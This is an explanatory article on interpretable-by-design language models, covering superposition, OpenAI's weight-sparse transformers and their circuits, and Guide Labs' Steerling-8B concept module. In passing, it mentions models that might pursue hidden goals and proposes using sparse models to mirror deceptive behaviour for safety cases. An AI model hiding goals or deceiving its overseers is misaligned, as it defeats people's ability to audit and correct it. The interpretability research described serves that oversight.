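# Can language models built to be interpretable reach production and frontier size?

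## Why dense models are hard to read, and what building in interpretability means

A large language model is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, in the usual design, predicts the next token. Engineers choose its layout and training procedure, but they do not write the rules it follows. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the predictions are good. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out afterwards what method those numbers carry out.

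Nearly all deployed language models are dense, meaning that almost every one of those numbers is nonzero. Most interpretability researchers build tools to explain a dense model after training, an approach known as post-hoc interpretability. A smaller group works on interpretability by design, changing the training itself so that the network comes out with parts a person can read. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, building networks whose units each carry a single meaning might stay impractical until orders of magnitude more compute is available. Since then, teams at OpenAI and Guide Labs have each trained language models meant to be interpretable, and they have drawn very different conclusions about how large such models can get.

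### Inside a transformer

Almost every large language model is a transformer. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the *hidden dimension*, typically several thousand in models that people use. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the *residual stream*. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes every component as reading from the stream and adding its result back. Components in different layers can affect one another only through the stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities.

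Each layer has two parts. *Attention* moves information between positions. At each token, it scores the earlier tokens for relevance and brings in a weighted mixture of the information in their vectors. For example, attention lets a model connect the end of a quotation to its opening twenty tokens earlier. The *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network) works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to produce the update. The MLPs hold about two-thirds of a model's parameters, according to the introductory guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026).

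A *weight* is a single entry in one of these matrices. Training sets its value, which then stays the same for every input. An *activation* is a value the network computes while processing a particular input, so it changes from token to token. The intermediate units of an MLP are its *neurons*, and each has one activation per token.

The first obstacle to reading a dense model is the number of connections between its neurons. With a hidden dimension of 4,000, each MLP neuron has 4,000 incoming weights and 4,000 outgoing ones, nearly all nonzero, and a full description of what the neuron does would have to cover them all. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) contrasts these thousands of connections with the few dozen per neuron that its researchers aim for in their sparse models.

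### Superposition

Dense wiring would be less of a problem if each neuron stood for one recognisable thing, because a person could then label the neurons and look only at the strong connections. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note that some neurons do match a clean property of the input, but that such neurons seem rare in large language models. The rest are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues explore *superposition* as the explanation, and much later work starts from it.

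A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French". Researchers usually assume that a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of activations, and that the feature's strength is how far the activation vector extends along that direction. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, so if a network represents more features than it has dimensions, some of their directions must overlap.

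Three features in two dimensions are enough to see what happens. Draw three arrows of length 1 from the same point, 120 degrees apart:

*w*₁ = (1, 0),  *w*₂ = (−½, √3/2),  *w*₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

To store the features, scale each arrow by the strength of its feature and add the results. To read a feature back, take the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's arrow. The dot product of an arrow with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is the cosine of 120 degrees, which is −½. So if the strengths are *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃,

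reading of feature 1 = *f*₁ − ½*f*₂ − ½*f*₃,

and likewise for the other two. Every reading picks up minus half of each other feature. This contamination is called interference. Neural networks have a cheap way to remove some of it, a function called ReLU that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone.

| Active features (strength 1) | Stored vector | Readings of 1, 2, 3 | After ReLU |
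|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 only | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (½, √3/2) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, this readout recovers it exactly. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that this holds at any strength. With two active, the readout finds the right pair but at half strength. With all three equally active, the arrows cancel and the stored vector is the same as when no features are active, so no readout can tell the two cases apart.

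*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three arrows for red, green and blue. A dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3) land on the same point of the plane. But if no colour mixes more than two of the primaries, each point corresponds to exactly one colour. The simple readout therefore causes the half-strength readings in the third row of the table, and a better one could recover both features in full, whereas in the last row the information is lost.

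The error from overlap depends on how often features are active together. Suppose that each of the three features is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others. Two or more are then active together on about 3 inputs in 10,000. Giving two features perpendicular directions and dropping the third would instead produce an error every time the third occurs, or on 100 inputs in 10,000. Overlap would lose this advantage if each feature were active half the time, because two or more would then be active together on half of all inputs. Shi and colleagues work out a smaller case, in which two features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. If each is active with probability *p*, sharing gives a total expected error of 2*p*², against *p* for dropping one of them, so sharing produces less error whenever *p* is below one half.

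These arrangements emerge during training without anyone designing them. Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active all the time, the networks kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and discarded the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. Larger spaces have room for far more features than these two-dimensional examples suggest, because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. A network with a hidden dimension of 4,000 could in principle represent many times 4,000 features with only slight interference.

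A network with more features than neurons is hard to read because no relabelling or rotation of the coordinates can give each feature its own neuron, and any one weight may serve several unrelated computations.

Superposition remains a hypothesis about large models. Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear how far their toy results carry over to real networks. The existence of polysemantic neurons does not prove it. Shi and colleagues give a counterexample in which two features are stored on perpendicular axes, one per neuron, and then rotated by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the features still do not overlap, and rotating them back restores the original arrangement. Polysemantic units also appear in models with spare capacity. According to the same survey, no one has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition. Researchers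 who design an architecture to relieve superposition are assuming that the share is large.

### Sparse weights, sparse activations and mixtures of experts

If crowding and dense wiring make models hard to read, sparsity is the obvious remedy, but the word has several meanings in this literature. A hypothetical MLP layer helps distinguish them. Its input vector has 1,000 entries and it has 4,000 neurons, so it has 4 million incoming weights.

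*Weight sparsity* removes connections. If 1 weight in 100 is nonzero, 40,000 remain, or about ten per neuron. Those ten are few enough for a person to list, and they are the same for every input. The sparsest models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the OpenAI study (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), have only about 1 nonzero weight in 1,000.

*Activation sparsity* means that only some neurons are active on a given input. If 1 activation in 4 is nonzero, 1,000 of the 4,000 neurons are active on this token, and a different 1,000 may be active on the next. Each neuron still has all 1,000 of its incoming weights. A model can have both kinds of sparsity, and Gao and colleagues impose both, with roughly 1 activation in 4 nonzero.

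A *mixture of experts* splits the layer into blocks, called experts, and uses a small router to pick a few of them per token. Choosing two of eight blocks of 500 neurons would again run 1,000 neurons. But the router chooses whole blocks. *Spark Transformer* (2025) explains that every neuron in a chosen block runs, which suits the hardware that trains very large models. Gao and colleagues class such models as weight-dense because almost all the weights inside each expert are nonzero. Activation sparsity is a separate property here too. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) treats each expert as an ordinary feed-forward network and finds that its activations are about as sparse as those in dense models.

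The confusion matters because many frontier systems are mixtures of experts, which people routinely describe as sparse. That sparsity saves computation but doesn't reduce the number of connections a person would have to trace through any one neuron. Elhage and colleagues predicted that mixtures of experts would show less superposition, because using dedicated neurons takes less computation when most of them stay idle. Shi and colleagues looked for a direct test of this prediction and found none.

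Sparsity means something different again in the three-arrow example, where it refers to how rarely a feature occurs in the data, and this rarity is why superposition is useful.

### Two meanings of "interpretable by design"

Gao and colleagues want a model whose circuits can be fully understood. A circuit is the subset of units and connections that carries out a particular behaviour. By this demanding standard, a model is interpretable if someone can pick a behaviour, isolate its circuit, and follow every step of the computation, weight by weight, from the input tokens to the output. Gao and colleagues do not claim to have achieved this for whole models. They have explained selected circuits for simple tasks, and their own account leaves large parts of the models uninterpreted.

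Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in the Guide Labs study *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, instead build a readable layer through which the output must pass. Their model, Steerling-8B, is an ordinary densely wired transformer for most of its depth. Just before the output, a concept module rewrites the final vector as a sum of contributions from concepts, some of them named in advance, plus a remainder that no concept accounts for. The score of every output token then splits exactly into the same parts. A user can see how much the concept "sports" raised a word's score, and can turn the concept down and watch the output change. The user can't see how the earlier layers identified the text as being about sports. Madsen and colleagues explicitly limit their guarantee to certain specified questions about an output, and they do not claim that humans can understand the whole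 model.

Much of the disagreement over scale comes from people using "interpretable" in these different senses. Gao and colleagues write that training interpretable frontier models from scratch by their method will be infeasible. Madsen and colleagues write that interpretability adds a small, fixed overhead that does not grow with the model. These statements could both be true, since there is little reason to expect a constraint on every weight to add the same overhead as an extra layer near the output. Even if people agreed on the terms, they could still need different things from interpretability. A readable last step may be enough for someone who has to explain to a customer why a model gave a particular answer, but it may not reassure someone who worries that the model pursues a hidden goal in its middle layers.

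### Two targets and three views

"Large enough to matter" also has two meanings. *Production size* covers the models that organisations deploy in products and internal systems, from a few billion parameters up. Steerling-8B, with 8 billion, is near the lower end. *Frontier size* means the size of the largest training runs of the day, so it keeps increasing, and it is better measured in training compute than in parameters. Success at production size is evidence about the frontier only if the costs and benefits follow a trend that holds across the whole range between them. Madsen and colleagues, for instance, trained at 8 billion parameters, so their claims about frontier scale are projections. Parameter counts also need care because a weight-sparse model has two, the total and the number that are nonzero, which can differ a thousandfold.

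Researchers take three views of how to make language models interpretable. Gao and colleagues treat weight-sparse models as small research models, which they consider too inefficient ever to compete with dense ones but readable in enough detail to show researchers what to look for in larger networks. Madsen and colleagues hold that a concept module already makes a model interpretable at production size, and that the approach will keep working up to frontier size. Others would leave models dense and explain them after training with sparse autoencoders and related tools. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have already used these tools to find circuits in production models.

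## The case for weight-sparse models as small, fully readable specimens

Gao and colleagues trained networks with very few connections. Thousands of connections per neuron may be what makes ordinary networks too hard for people to understand, so a network with far fewer might work in a way that someone can follow. They built these networks for research rather than as products. When they announced the work in November 2025, they gave their main aim as a fully interpretable model of moderate size, which could help researchers develop a general theory of cognition. Their paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, calls such models "model organisms", the term biologists use for species like the fruit fly that they study closely to learn about others.

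### Training with very few connections

Gao and colleagues started with an ordinary transformer in the style of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. In most experiments it has 8 layers, a hidden dimension of 2,048 and a context length of 256 tokens. They trained it on Python code written by base versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, using 10 billion tokens of especially simple, repetitive code and 25 billion tokens of more varied code. They hoped that simple data would let interesting circuits appear in small models, but did not test whether it made a difference. Their findings therefore apply to models of Python and provide little direct evidence about models of general text.

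In each training step, AdamW, a standard optimiser, first adjusts every weight to improve next-token prediction. The training code then keeps the same fraction of entries in every matrix, choosing those with the largest absolute values, and sets the rest to zero. For example, if half the entries are kept, a matrix with weights 0.9, −0.4, 0.1 and 0.05 after the update becomes 0.9, −0.4, 0 and 0. The optimiser still computes updates for the zeroed weights, so a connection can return if an update makes its weight large enough to be kept.

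Training starts with a dense network, and the number of weights allowed to be nonzero (the L0) falls steadily over the first half of the run, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. The sparsest models end with about 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero. Removing weights gradually helps the optimiser substantially, but only if the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, rises as the L0 falls. The learning rate is scaled in proportion to 1/√L0, so cutting the nonzero weights a hundredfold raises it tenfold. Each neuron also keeps at least four nonzero weights, a rule meant to stop neurons from becoming permanently inactive. Gao and colleagues found that this rule made predictions worse and had no clear effect on interpretability, and they are unsure whether they would use it again.

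A milder constraint applies to activations. Wherever the attention and MLP blocks compute a set of activations, the model keeps the largest quarter and sets the rest to zero. Adding some activation sparsity to weight sparsity improved results, but too much made them worse.

One component is deliberately left dense, a table of 2,048 by 2,048 numbers with one for each pair of tokens in the vocabulary. It adds to the output a score for how often one token follows another. People can read the table directly, and the sparse weights don't have to memorise common pairs.

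### Measuring how readable a model is

To compare how readable models are, Gao and colleagues measured the size of the smallest circuit that can carry out a simple task. A *node* in their circuits is a single neuron, a single attention channel, or a single place where a layer reads from or writes to one coordinate of the residual stream. An *edge* is one nonzero weight joining two nodes. The simplest MLP circuit, with one neuron reading one coordinate and writing to another, has three nodes and two edges. These nodes are much smaller than the units in many earlier circuit studies, which treat a whole attention head or MLP layer as one unit.

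The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. In one, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must work out from an earlier line whether a variable holds a set or a string, because that determines the code that follows. In others, it must work out whether a line is part of a `for` loop or a `while` loop, or how many brackets a list needs at its end.

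For each task, a pruning procedure searches for the smallest set of nodes that can perform it. Every node gets a mask, a switch that either leaves it on or deletes it for all inputs and positions. Deleting a node means fixing its activation at its average over the training data (mean ablation). The procedure adjusts the masks by gradient descent to lower both the task error and the number of nodes left on. A hard on/off switch has no useful gradient, so the procedure uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead. Gao and colleagues ran this search 256 times with different settings for each pairing of model and task.

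Pruning stops at a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. Guessing between two options would give a loss of 0.69. The readability score is the geometric mean, across tasks, of the number of edges in the resulting circuits, which keeps one task with a very large circuit from dominating the score.

By this measure, the circuits in a weight-sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Matching the loss matters, since a weak model might have small circuits simply because it has learned less. The gap held across the target losses tested.

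A small circuit that performs a task alone might still not be what the full model relies on. Gao and colleagues tested this by deleting only the circuit's nodes and leaving the rest of the network intact. Performance on the task collapsed, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient. However, the pruned circuit might still compute its answer differently from the whole model. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicated the main results and argued that this may often be the case.

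### A circuit small enough to draw

The string-closing task is a successful example of full readability. Given the text `print("hello`, the model must continue with `")` and not `')`. In its vocabulary, a bracket and the adjoining quotation mark form one token, so the opening token is either `("` or `('`.

The circuit depends on how attention scores the earlier tokens. An attention layer contains many *heads*, each of which scores and mixes tokens separately. A head computes a *query*, a *key* and a *value* at every token. The better an earlier token's key matches the current token's query, the more of the earlier token's value the head copies to the current token.

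OpenAI's walk-through of the circuit runs as follows.

1. The opening token's embedding marks a double quote on one coordinate of the residual stream and a single quote on another.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP read both coordinates. One neuron is positive for either kind of quote, which makes it a quote detector. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so its sign gives the type. Each writes its result to a coordinate of its own.
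3. In layer 10, one attention head uses the quote detector as its key and the quote type as its value. Its query at the last token is the same positive number whatever the text. The head therefore looks past "hello" to the token with the strongest key, the opening quote, and copies that token's type to the end of the text.
4. A positive copied value raises the score of `")`, and a negative one raises the score of `')`.

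The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Four edges carry the two original coordinates into the two neurons, two carry the neurons' results out, two carry those results into the key and the value, and one writes the answer.

Gao and colleagues also checked parts of this account outside the task. Over the whole training distribution, holding the query constant raised the loss by less than a fifth as much as zeroing it did, so treating the query as constant is a fair simplification. On ordinary Python, where most text has nothing to do with closing strings, they found that some nodes kept their meaning but others did not.

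The circuit's four central parts (two neurons, a query-key channel and a value channel) have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Because so few other edges remain, Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could have found the mechanism by following the connections, without knowing the task in advance. That would be a large step beyond pruning, which can only explain behaviours that a researcher has already thought to test.

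### A useful prediction and a harder circuit

In the bracket task, the model must end a simple list with `]` and a list inside another list with `]]`. One attention head in its circuit attends about equally to all earlier tokens and averages a signal that is strong only on opening brackets, so the average measures nesting depth. A head two layers later pushes the output towards `]]` only when that average is high enough.

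Averaging is an unreliable way to count opening brackets because the result also depends on the list's length. Suppose the signal is 1 on an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. A nested list with two opening brackets in 20 tokens averages 0.1, and a simple list of the same length with one averages 0.05, so a threshold between them can separate the two. If the nested list runs to 200 tokens, its average drops to 0.01, and the circuit should misclassify it as a simple list. Gao and colleagues tested this on the unpruned model, which failed as predicted, closing long nested lists with a single bracket. They could also cause the opposite error by placing unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a simple list.

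This is stronger evidence than the circuit's size, because the researchers used the explanation to predict a mistake they had not yet seen. They found that dense models of similar ability also fail on long lists. The dense models could fail for a different reason, but this hints that something learned from a readable model can carry over to an unreadable one.

The bracket circuit is much less self-contained than the string circuit. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The description also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that Gao and colleagues judged redundant or secondary, and these have another 1,217 such edges. To get a clean description, they removed some components by hand and strengthened others to compensate. They warn that such rescaling needs care because it can hide superposition.

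| Behaviour | Parts in the description | Edges from those parts to the rest of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 41, including the 9 in the circuit |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 attention channels | 100 |
| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 from omitted parts |

The researchers found that the model tracks a variable's type in two steps. When the code first assigns a value to a variable named `current`, one attention head copies the name onto the token that shows the type. When the name appears again later, another head uses it to find that token and copies the type forward. The researchers believe this account but call it partial. They expect that both this circuit and the bracket circuit would be difficult to trace without task-specific examples.

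Gao and colleagues picked the three tasks because they seemed simple, yet each still took a researcher about a day.

### Reading one weight at a time

Studying hand-picked tasks doesn't show what the rest of a sparse model is like. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers and examined when each one matters on text similar to the model's training data. Their method doesn't require choosing a behaviour to study, and it needs almost no human labour.

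They set one weight to zero, run the model over a body of text, and record the positions where its predictions change most. A language model reads those passages and proposes up to 100 short rules, in the form of Python functions, for when the weight matters. Testing a rule *f* means removing the weight everywhere except where *f* holds and seeing how much of the damage disappears:

recovery(*f*) = 1 − (loss with the weight kept only where *f* holds − original loss) / (loss with the weight removed everywhere − original loss)

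A recovery of 1 means that keeping the weight only where the rule holds preserves all of its useful effect. A rule that held almost everywhere would also score well, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also test keeping the weight only where the rule does *not* hold, which should recover almost nothing if the rule is good. They count a weight as interpretable if its best rule recovers at least 75% of the effect, the opposite rule recovers at most 25%, and the best rule applies to no more than half of all positions.

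One weight in the OpenAI model passes the test almost perfectly. According to its rule, the weight matters only when the current token is `import` or `from`, which begin Python import statements. Keeping the weight only on those tokens recovers all of its effect, while keeping it only on other tokens recovers none.

A rule might fit only the passages the language model used to write it. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore scored each rule again on fresh text, and then on ten more slices, where they required the average score to pass the threshold reliably. They compared the OpenAI model with a sparse and a dense model Drori had trained on simple English stories, and with Pythia-70m, a standard dense model.

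| Share of sampled nonzero weights that pass | Original text | Fresh text | Reliably, over ten slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Python model, Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model, Drori | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model, Drori | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

An ICML 2026 abstract of the work, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives ranges of 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which match the middle column. The stricter test lowers every figure but increases the ratio of sparse to dense. The cleanest comparison is between the two story models, which share an architecture and a training corpus, and the reliable share is about six times higher in the sparse one.

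The results look better for the weights in sparse models whose removal does the most damage, about a quarter of which have a reliable rule. Individual weights can also be more informative than the neuron they feed. One neuron in the Python model responds to numbers and has only nine incoming weights. The method found a separate rule for each weight, including some for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

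Even so, 85% of the sampled nonzero weights in the best model have no reliable description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim argue that the great majority of all parameters are interpretable if the zeros count as trivially explained. The zeros do leave much less to read, but they explain none of the model's behaviour, so the share of nonzero weights that can be described is more informative. That share, 15%, may be an underestimate, because rules about nearby tokens cannot express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person". It also depends on which language model writes the rules. Switching between four of them moved the rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the ranking of the models stayed the same. Each rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

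### What happens as the models grow

The argument for larger specimens depends on how readability and capability change together. Gao and colleagues trained models with many combinations of total size and L0, measuring capability by pretraining loss and readability by circuit size.

With the total size fixed, lowering the L0 makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Each total size has its own curve of the best available trade-offs between circuit size and prediction quality, called the capability-interpretability frontier, and changing the L0 only moves a model along that curve.

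Increasing the hidden dimension while keeping the L0 the same improves both loss and circuit size, which shifts the whole tradeoff curve between them. The wider model has no more nonzero weights than the narrow one, but training can choose among far more ways to place them. In the earlier example, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 neurons had 40,000 nonzero weights, or about ten per neuron. Doubling both dimensions raises the number of possible positions from 4 million to 16 million, and the same 40,000 weights come to five per neuron. With the extra neurons, two concepts that had to share a neuron can also each have their own.

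So a larger model does not have to be less readable, as long as it gains width and not connections. OpenAI's summary of the work presents this as a sign that models can become both more capable and more interpretable.

Longer training lowered the loss but generally enlarged the circuits. A smaller circuit also doesn't necessarily have simpler nodes. Gao and colleagues tested whether circuits still worked when each node was limited to two values, on and off. Wider models tended to tolerate this better at a fixed L0, but at a fixed total size, less sparse models did. The results were noisy, but they suggest that squeezing a task into fewer connections can leave each node carrying more information in the exact strength of its activation, which a full explanation would also have to account for.

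### The limit so far, and the plan

The favourable trend has so far been shown only up to a limited size. Gao and colleagues write that it remains a challenge to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the models interpretable. They have not proved that their method can go no further, but the smallest production models have around a hundred times as many nonzero parameters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, repeats the limit in its account of the same work.

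Some later models have more nonzero weights, but they don't clearly extend the result. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers of about 416 million total parameters at several levels of sparsity, from fully dense to 90% zeros. The model with 25% zeros has over 300 million nonzero weights, and the one with 90% has about 42 million. But with the same hidden dimension of 2,048, even the sparsest model has about 200 incoming connections per neuron on average, far more than the few dozen that OpenAI had in mind. The models also learned only one narrow skill, predicting the next step of short logic proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. Sheng and Fu were studying how the extraction method affects the circuits that researchers report, not how large a readable model can be.

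*Sparse Transformer* (2026) takes a related approach, using MLPs in which only a few neurons are active at a time. It reports neurons that mostly respond to one concept. It also reports a power law relating width, sparsity and loss, under which a moderate increase in width can make up for extreme sparsity. Width has a similar benefit in weight-sparse models, but here the activations are sparse, so the results do not show that a network with few connections stays readable as it grows.

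Weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability, which is why Gao and colleagues rule out training frontier models this way. This obstacle is separate from readability, so more efficient sparse training would not by itself make a larger model's circuits understandable.

Gao and colleagues plan to build a series of readable models up to the capability of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and to catalogue the wiring patterns that recur in them. Researchers could then look for the same patterns in frontier models. GPT-3 is far behind today's systems, so the plan's value depends on whether small sparse models and large dense ones solve problems in similar ways. Gao and colleagues call this plausible, citing the shared failure on long lists and the fact that the same tokens tend to be hard for sparse and dense models to predict. The correlation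 is about as strong as that between two dense models trained from different random starting points. This is weak support, because some tokens are hard to predict by any method.

A weight-sparse GPT-3 might still be hard to read. When Gao and colleagues announced the work, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how it would scale to larger circuits, such as those for a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. In the paper's discussion, Gao and colleagues expect that even on optimistic assumptions, complex behaviours will produce extremely large and complicated circuits, which people may need automated tools to understand. On pessimistic assumptions, capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description.

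Gao and colleagues suggest a less ambitious fallback, which is to train a sparse model to mirror a frontier model on one narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception or the refusal of harmful requests, using learned maps called bridges to connect the two. They accept that this might never fully explain the frontier model, but think it could still be useful in a safety case, the structured argument a developer makes that a system is safe enough to use.

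## The case that interpretability can be built in at production size

Gao and colleagues would use small readable models to learn about large unreadable ones. Guide Labs, a company that Julius Adebayo co-founded and runs, wants people to be able to question the large model directly. In February 2026 it released Steerling-8B, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. The announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), describes a model that can trace any text it generates to the prompt, to concepts a person can understand, and to its training data. Madsen and colleagues, who work for Guide Labs, followed with a technical report in June. The measurements behind the case are therefore the company's own, but the weights and code are public, so other groups can repeat the tests.

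### The argument against explaining models afterwards

Ordinary training rewards a model only for good predictions. It does not encourage the network to keep information in separate, meaningful variables, or to respond sensibly when someone deletes part of its input. Post-hoc methods assume the network has these properties anyway, and Madsen and colleagues argue that each popular method fails where its assumption is false.

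A probe, for example, is a simple classifier that researchers train to detect a concept in a model's activations. If a probe detects "sports" with perfect accuracy, the information is present, but the model may never use it. Deleting words to see which ones mattered can mislead because the usual stand-ins for a missing word, such as a vector of zeros, never appeared in training, so the output may change only because the input is unfamiliar. A written chain of thought can give plausible reasons that played no part in producing the answer. Sparse autoencoders find striking features, but Korznikov and colleagues (2026) reported that autoencoders with random features matched trained ones on some standard tests.

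In *Interpretable Intelligence*, Adebayo (2024) describes a simple check of this kind. He replaces the weights in the last layer of an image classifier with random numbers, then applies fifteen methods that highlight the important parts of a picture. The methods still produce plausible highlights. An explanation that looks convincing even for a broken model is weak evidence about how a working model decides.

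Even a perfect post-hoc method would face a further objection, because many different networks can fit the same data equally well. Two training runs may therefore reach the same accuracy through different internal computations. Brunet and colleagues (2022) showed that models with nearly identical accuracy can have contradictory explanations, in which the same feature supports an answer in one model and opposes it in another. An accurate explanation of one model may thus describe a chance result of its training run, and an edit based on that explanation may fail on the next version.

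Madsen and colleagues respond by setting the form of the explanation before training starts. Every run uses the same list of named concepts, the same representation of a missing word, and the same rule for dividing up an output. Two runs will still give different numbers, but the numbers are comparable.

This argument matters most to an organisation that retrains its model often and wants its explanations and controls to carry over. It matters less to someone auditing a single deployed model, who needs to know what that particular training run happened to produce. The fixed terms also cover only the concepts named in advance. Steerling-8B learns three times as many concepts without labels, and nothing ensures that those stay the same from one run to the next.

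### Five conditions

Madsen and colleagues define inherent interpretability relative to a particular kind of question, such as how much each concept contributed to the score of an output token. A model is inherently interpretable for that question if its training produces five properties:

1. *Nativeness*: the variables in the explanation take part in the computation that produces the output.
2. *Agreement*: the explanation predicts the effect of an intervention before anyone tries it. If it implies that removing "sports" will lower a word's score by 0.8 and the score falls by 0.7, the error is 0.1, which must be within a stated tolerance.
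3. *Validity*: the interventions are of a kind the model met in training.
4. *Interpretation*: the description of each variable accurately states what the variable encodes.
5. *Coverage*: the explained variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the developer reports the rest.

The first three conditions concern cause and effect, and the last two concern meaning. A model can satisfy the first group and fail the second. In one of the report's examples, a variable named "sports" also carries information about gender. The explanation correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the variable, but the variable's name is incomplete because it leaves out gender.

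The definition leaves the tolerance and the required coverage open, so calling a model inherently interpretable means little until someone states both numbers. The term also does not imply full transparency. In their summary of the report, Madsen and colleagues call Steerling-8B "not a fully transparent model". Adebayo, in the 2026 revision of his essay, calls it "fully transparent by design", which goes well beyond what the report defines or tests.

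### A library of 33,000 concepts

The interpretation condition requires training text with labels that people recognise. Madsen and colleagues found no suitable collection, so they built a labelling system called Atlas, which works in three stages.

They first sampled 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers, mathematics and code, and cut them into 44 million chunks, typically of 150 to 256 tokens. Mistral-Small, an open language model with 24 billion parameters, tagged each chunk with 10 to 15 short phrases about its topic, purpose, tone and other features. This produced about 500 million tags, of which 14 million were distinct.

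They then grouped the tags by meaning into 80,000 clusters, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" ended up in the same cluster. Mistral-Small rated the clusters for coherence, and about 17,000 failed. The model then wrote a name and a one-sentence description for each of the others, and merging near-duplicates reduced the list to just over 33,000 concepts. Finally, the team trained a much smaller model to assign these concepts to new text and ran it over the whole training corpus, around 11 billion chunks.

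The finished vocabulary has 33,732 labels. About 33,600 are concepts that came from the clustering, and science accounts for 38% of the vocabulary. Madsen and colleagues wrote the other labels themselves: about 80 for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups, and 8 for categories relevant to alignment. The vocabulary therefore covers the subjects of texts in far more detail than it covers the conduct that worries safety researchers.

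The labels are also noisy. Mistral-Small rated how well each label fit its chunk, from 1 for an absent concept to 5 for a central one. Concepts in the original sample averaged 3.50, while those the smaller model predicted on new text averaged 2.94, a moderate connection. Human raters gave scores about 0.4 points higher on matched samples.

A language model can write a fluent name for a meaningless cluster, so Madsen and colleagues also tested the names on people. For each of 100 concepts, nine annotators saw only the words most characteristic of the concept's chunks. They found a recognisable idea in 55% of their responses and called the words incoherent or noisy in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, annotators rated several possible names without knowing where each came from. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other annotators had written and 2.72 for names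 borrowed from similar but distinct concepts.

This is good evidence that Atlas gives sensible names to patterns in text, but it doesn't show that a variable inside Steerling-8B encodes the concept it is named after.

### From masked text to an exact sum

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. During training, the software replaces a random share of the tokens with a blank marker, and the model learns to predict the originals. To write, the model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many passes.

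The model works in blocks of 64 tokens. Within a block, each position can use information from every other position, including later ones. Between blocks, information flows only forwards, an arrangement called *block-causal*. The model can therefore store its results for finished blocks and reuse them, as ordinary language models do with earlier tokens.

Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly to meet the validity condition. Because blanks appear throughout the model's training, replacing a word with a blank is a fair way to test what happens without that word. Concepts also tend to span phrases, and a diffusion model can adjust several positions together. The concept module does not need diffusion, and the team also trained next-token models that contain one.

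The module comes after the last transformer layer, where the model has a hidden state *h*, a vector of 4,096 numbers, for each position. A small network gives each named concept an activation between 0 and 1. Every concept also has a learned vector of its own. The module multiplies each vector by its concept's activation and adds up the results to get the known part, *k*. It builds an unknown part, *u*, in the same way from 101,196 concepts that the model learns without labels. The residual, *ε*, is whatever remains of the hidden state:

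*h* = *k* + *u* + *ε*

The output layer takes the dot product of this sum with a vector *w* for each token in the vocabulary, which is why each token's score (its *logit*) splits exactly:

score = *k*·*w* + *u*·*w* + *ε*·*w*

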